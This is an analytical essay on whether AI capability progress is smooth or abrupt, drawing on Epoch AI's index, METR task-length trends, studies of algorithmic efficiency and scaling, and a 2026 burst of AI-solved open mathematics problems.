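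But the trend line starts with OpenAI's o1-mini, so it leaves out the largest jump. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0 in the summer of 2024, and less than three months later o1-mini beat it by 6.6 points. Earlier, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the record was only 0.3 points higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's stay at the top of the index as the longest so far. So after GPT-4, the record stayed nearly flat for almost a year, rose slowly for a few months, jumped, and then climbed fairly steadily.

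Scores have recently risen faster. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, above the earlier trend. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 173.4, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. Both figures for Fable 5.2 are about 5 points higher than growth of 14 points a year since June would have produced, which puts the frontier four or five months ahead of that trend. The latest increase was still no larger than the one that came with the first reasoning models.

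### How an index smooths its benchmarks

Single benchmarks are a poor guide to long trends because, as Epoch AI notes, they tend to saturate within one to three years. The index treats a model's score on benchmark $b$ as an S-curve in its ability $C$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C-D_b)}}, \qquad \ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}=a_b(C-D_b),$$

where $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ its steepness. Suppose ability rises by 14 points a year and a benchmark takes two years to go from 10 to 90 percent. A sudden 6-point gain in ability would then raise a score of 50 percent to 72 percent, but a score of 2 percent only to 5 percent, and a score of 98 percent only to 99. The index converts all three changes back into the same 6 points. As old benchmarks fill up, harder ones take over, so the flat ends of the S-curves mostly disappear.

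The index also averages out gains that occur on only a few tests. The table compares Fable 5.2 with its predecessor, using scores from Mowshowitz and from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The last column shows the change in the logarithm on the left side of the second equation.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Change in log odds |
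|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (a simulated robot) | 27.6% | 64.9% | +1.58 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3% | 69.9% | +0.59 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 55.8% | 67.6% | +0.50 |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 87.6% | 85.6% | −0.17 |

The average change is 0.62, and the robot test accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total. Someone who tracked only robotics would call this release a breakthrough, even though ProgramBench showed little or no progress.

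The Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete freelance projects from start to finish, shows the same contrast. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 had the top score. In the same July tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. Fable 5 nearly doubled the success rate of Opus 4.8, which was released less than two weeks before it, but on Epoch AI's index it led the better of the other two models by 3.8 points, or about three months of progress.

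Reasoning, by contrast, improved results on many benchmarks at once, so averaging did not remove that jump from the index.

A straight line on the index also does not by itself mean exponential growth, because the points measure fitted ability and have no natural zero. The evaluation group METR uses a more easily interpreted measure, the time skilled people need for the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. In 2025 METR found that this task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faster, Please!'s *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* cites a report in The Economist that the latest models could finish jobs that take an engineer more than a working day, compared with under an hour at the start of 2025. That is at least three doublings in about a year and a half, so the pace has probably increased. The index rose by about 20 points over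 the same period, so a steady rise in points has accompanied roughly exponential growth in task length.

### A few large sources of training efficiency

Shah and colleagues expected many parallel streams of research to keep AI progress smooth, and older evidence seemed to support this. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes Grace's 2013 review of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and other areas of computing. In these areas, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. Grace thought these estimates were optimistic because people are more likely to notice and measure problems on which progress is fast.

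*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by removing or replacing individual improvements in small models and measuring how much more computation the models then needed. Most of the changes had each reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 1.5, and none of the later refinements had reduced it by a factor of much more than 2.

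The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. That is a third less than expected on a log scale, where the averaging view assumes that separate gains add up.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at different sizes. The advantage of the transformer over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one that took more computation to reach. They extrapolated this pattern to the amount of computation used for notable models in 2023:

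| Source of efficiency | Gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes thus supply 88 percent of the total, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress was more punctuated than the smooth trend suggests.

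How could two discoveries produce a steady curve? Gundlach and colleagues point to the growth in computation, which for notable models has been about 4.1-fold a year. If the transformer's advantage grows as a power $\delta$ of the computation $T$, then

$$f(T)\propto T^{\delta}, \qquad \text{yearly growth}=4.1^{\delta}.$$

Their estimate of 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM implies that $\delta$ is about 0.35. Measured efficiency would therefore have kept rising exponentially after 2017 even without any further discoveries, because developers were applying one discovery at ever larger scales. This is close to the view that growing effort makes the trend smooth, except that computing budgets grow instead of the number of researchers. The growth rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. A later variant of the transformer that is always twice as efficient as the standard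 one shows 63 percent annual growth relative to the LSTM but none relative to the standard transformer.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the same idea. Let capability be

$$Y=\min(A,T)\,T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the available algorithms. If $A$ suddenly leaps to 1,000 times $T$, capability does not jump at all. Instead it rises with the square of computation until $T$ catches up, which takes about five years at 4.1-fold a year. Anyone who measured algorithmic progress as $Y/T$ would see smooth exponential growth for those five years and then none until the next discovery.

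*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for why the gains depend on scale. Developers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they were already increasing their computing budgets. With fixed budgets, they might have found different methods that helped small models more.

The exact shares are uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extrapolate far beyond them. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25 percent, the two large changes still accounted for most of the log gain. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the total gain is 6.5 times theirs. If many small innovations supplied all of the difference, the two large changes would still account for about 72 percent of the log gain. The work stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning, which by another estimate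 was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation. Reasoning would be a third large step, at about the time the index jumped.

### Smooth curves from abruptly learned skills

As developers increase a language model's size and training data, its average prediction error falls along a smooth curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that this curve is the sum of many skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. Suppose that the $k$-th most useful skill matters for a fraction $p_k$ of predictions, that these fractions follow a power law, and that models learn the most useful skills first. After $n$ skills, the avoidable error that remains is

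$$L_n\propto\sum_{k>n}p_k, \qquad p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad\text{so } L_n\propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

After a model has learned $n$ skills, the next one removes only about $\alpha/n$ of the remaining error. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $n=1{,}000$, that is 0.01 percent, too little to see on the curve. If larger models learn proportionally more skills and model size grows exponentially, the error falls exponentially too. The smoothness comes from the order in which models learn the skills and from how little each one contributes, so it does not depend on good and bad luck averaging out.

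Michaud and colleagues first tested this on a set of artificial problems whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each problem abruptly, while their average error fell smoothly. The evidence from real language models was more mixed. The error on some words dropped suddenly once models reached a certain size, but the error on many others fell gradually, perhaps because predicting them takes several skills.

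Later theoretical work supports the arithmetic. Nam and colleagues (2024) solved a simplified model of the same artificial problems and reproduced the timing of the jumps in a small network. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved that another simple kind of network learns its components in sharp transitions that add up to a smooth power law. Both results assume that the components' frequencies or sizes follow a power law, so they do not show that language has this structure.

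Two other findings count against the simplest version. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) found in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps in ability disappear when a test gives partial credit, so the underlying skill may have been improving all along. Gundlach and colleagues found different slopes for LSTMs and transformers, though a network's design should not affect the slope if it depends only on how often skills appear in the data. The proposal could still hold if LSTMs need more and more capacity for each additional skill.

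### The burst of solved problems in mathematics

The clearest abrupt change is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than the total from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

AI's mathematical ability had been rising well before this. djbinder recalls that a few years ago language models could not reliably multiply numbers, and that by mid-2025 two companies' models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither improvement increased the number of open problems AI had solved. People have already solved the problems that were easy enough for them, so even the easiest open problems are roughly at the limit of human ability. An AI that improves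 steadily will solve almost none of them until it reaches that level.

After that, the size of the burst depends on how similar the problems are in difficulty. Suppose that AI can solve a problem once its ability exceeds the problem's difficulty, and that difficulties follow a normal distribution. Suppose also that the share of the 100 within reach rose from 2 to 34 percent as Epoch AI's index rose by 11 points between June and November. The standard deviation of difficulty would then be about 7 points, or half a year of progress at the earlier pace. This estimate is rough because many of the results came from unreleased models and the index covers much more than mathematics. But a steady rise in ability could produce the burst, and if the assumptions hold, another 11 points or so should bring the total to about 90 of the 100.

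Proofs have a second threshold, since one wrong step can ruin an argument. If a proof takes 200 steps and a model gets each one wrong 2 percent of the time, it completes the proof in about 2 percent of attempts. Halving the error rate raises the success rate to 13 percent, and halving it again raises the success rate to 37 percent.

The number of attempts also rose sharply. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent, using about three hours of ordinary computing per result. When someone first tries a capable model on thousands of problems, years of gradual improvement can show up in a single week. *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in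 a weekend* (Tom's Guide) describes a volunteer website whose count reached 2,616 within days of launch, although many of the problems were minor. A fixed list of 100 famous problems is harder to inflate this way, but a sudden increase in attempts can still make its solutions arrive closer together.

Some successes may also have led to others. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* dates the start of the wave to May 2026, when OpenAI disproved a geometry conjecture that had been open since 1946. A week later, human researchers adapted the method to disprove another major conjecture. Links like this would make records cluster even without a threshold.

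A single narrow technique is a less likely explanation. If AI had only become good at searching for counterexamples, counterexamples should make up most of its results, but Leech and colleagues count them as 21 percent of OpenAI's 372 results. djbinder finds that they make up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. A general new method could still have abruptly improved AI's ability across all of mathematics, much as reasoning raised scores across the index.

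Even if the ability rose smoothly, people could not use the trend to predict when particular problems would be solved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's observation that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Better forecasts would require a measure of how close models come to solving the problems they fail to solve. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published a list of its model's failures. Giving each new model the same 4,000 problems and the same computing budget would show whether the share solved climbs steadily from 9 percent or stays there until someone finds a new method.
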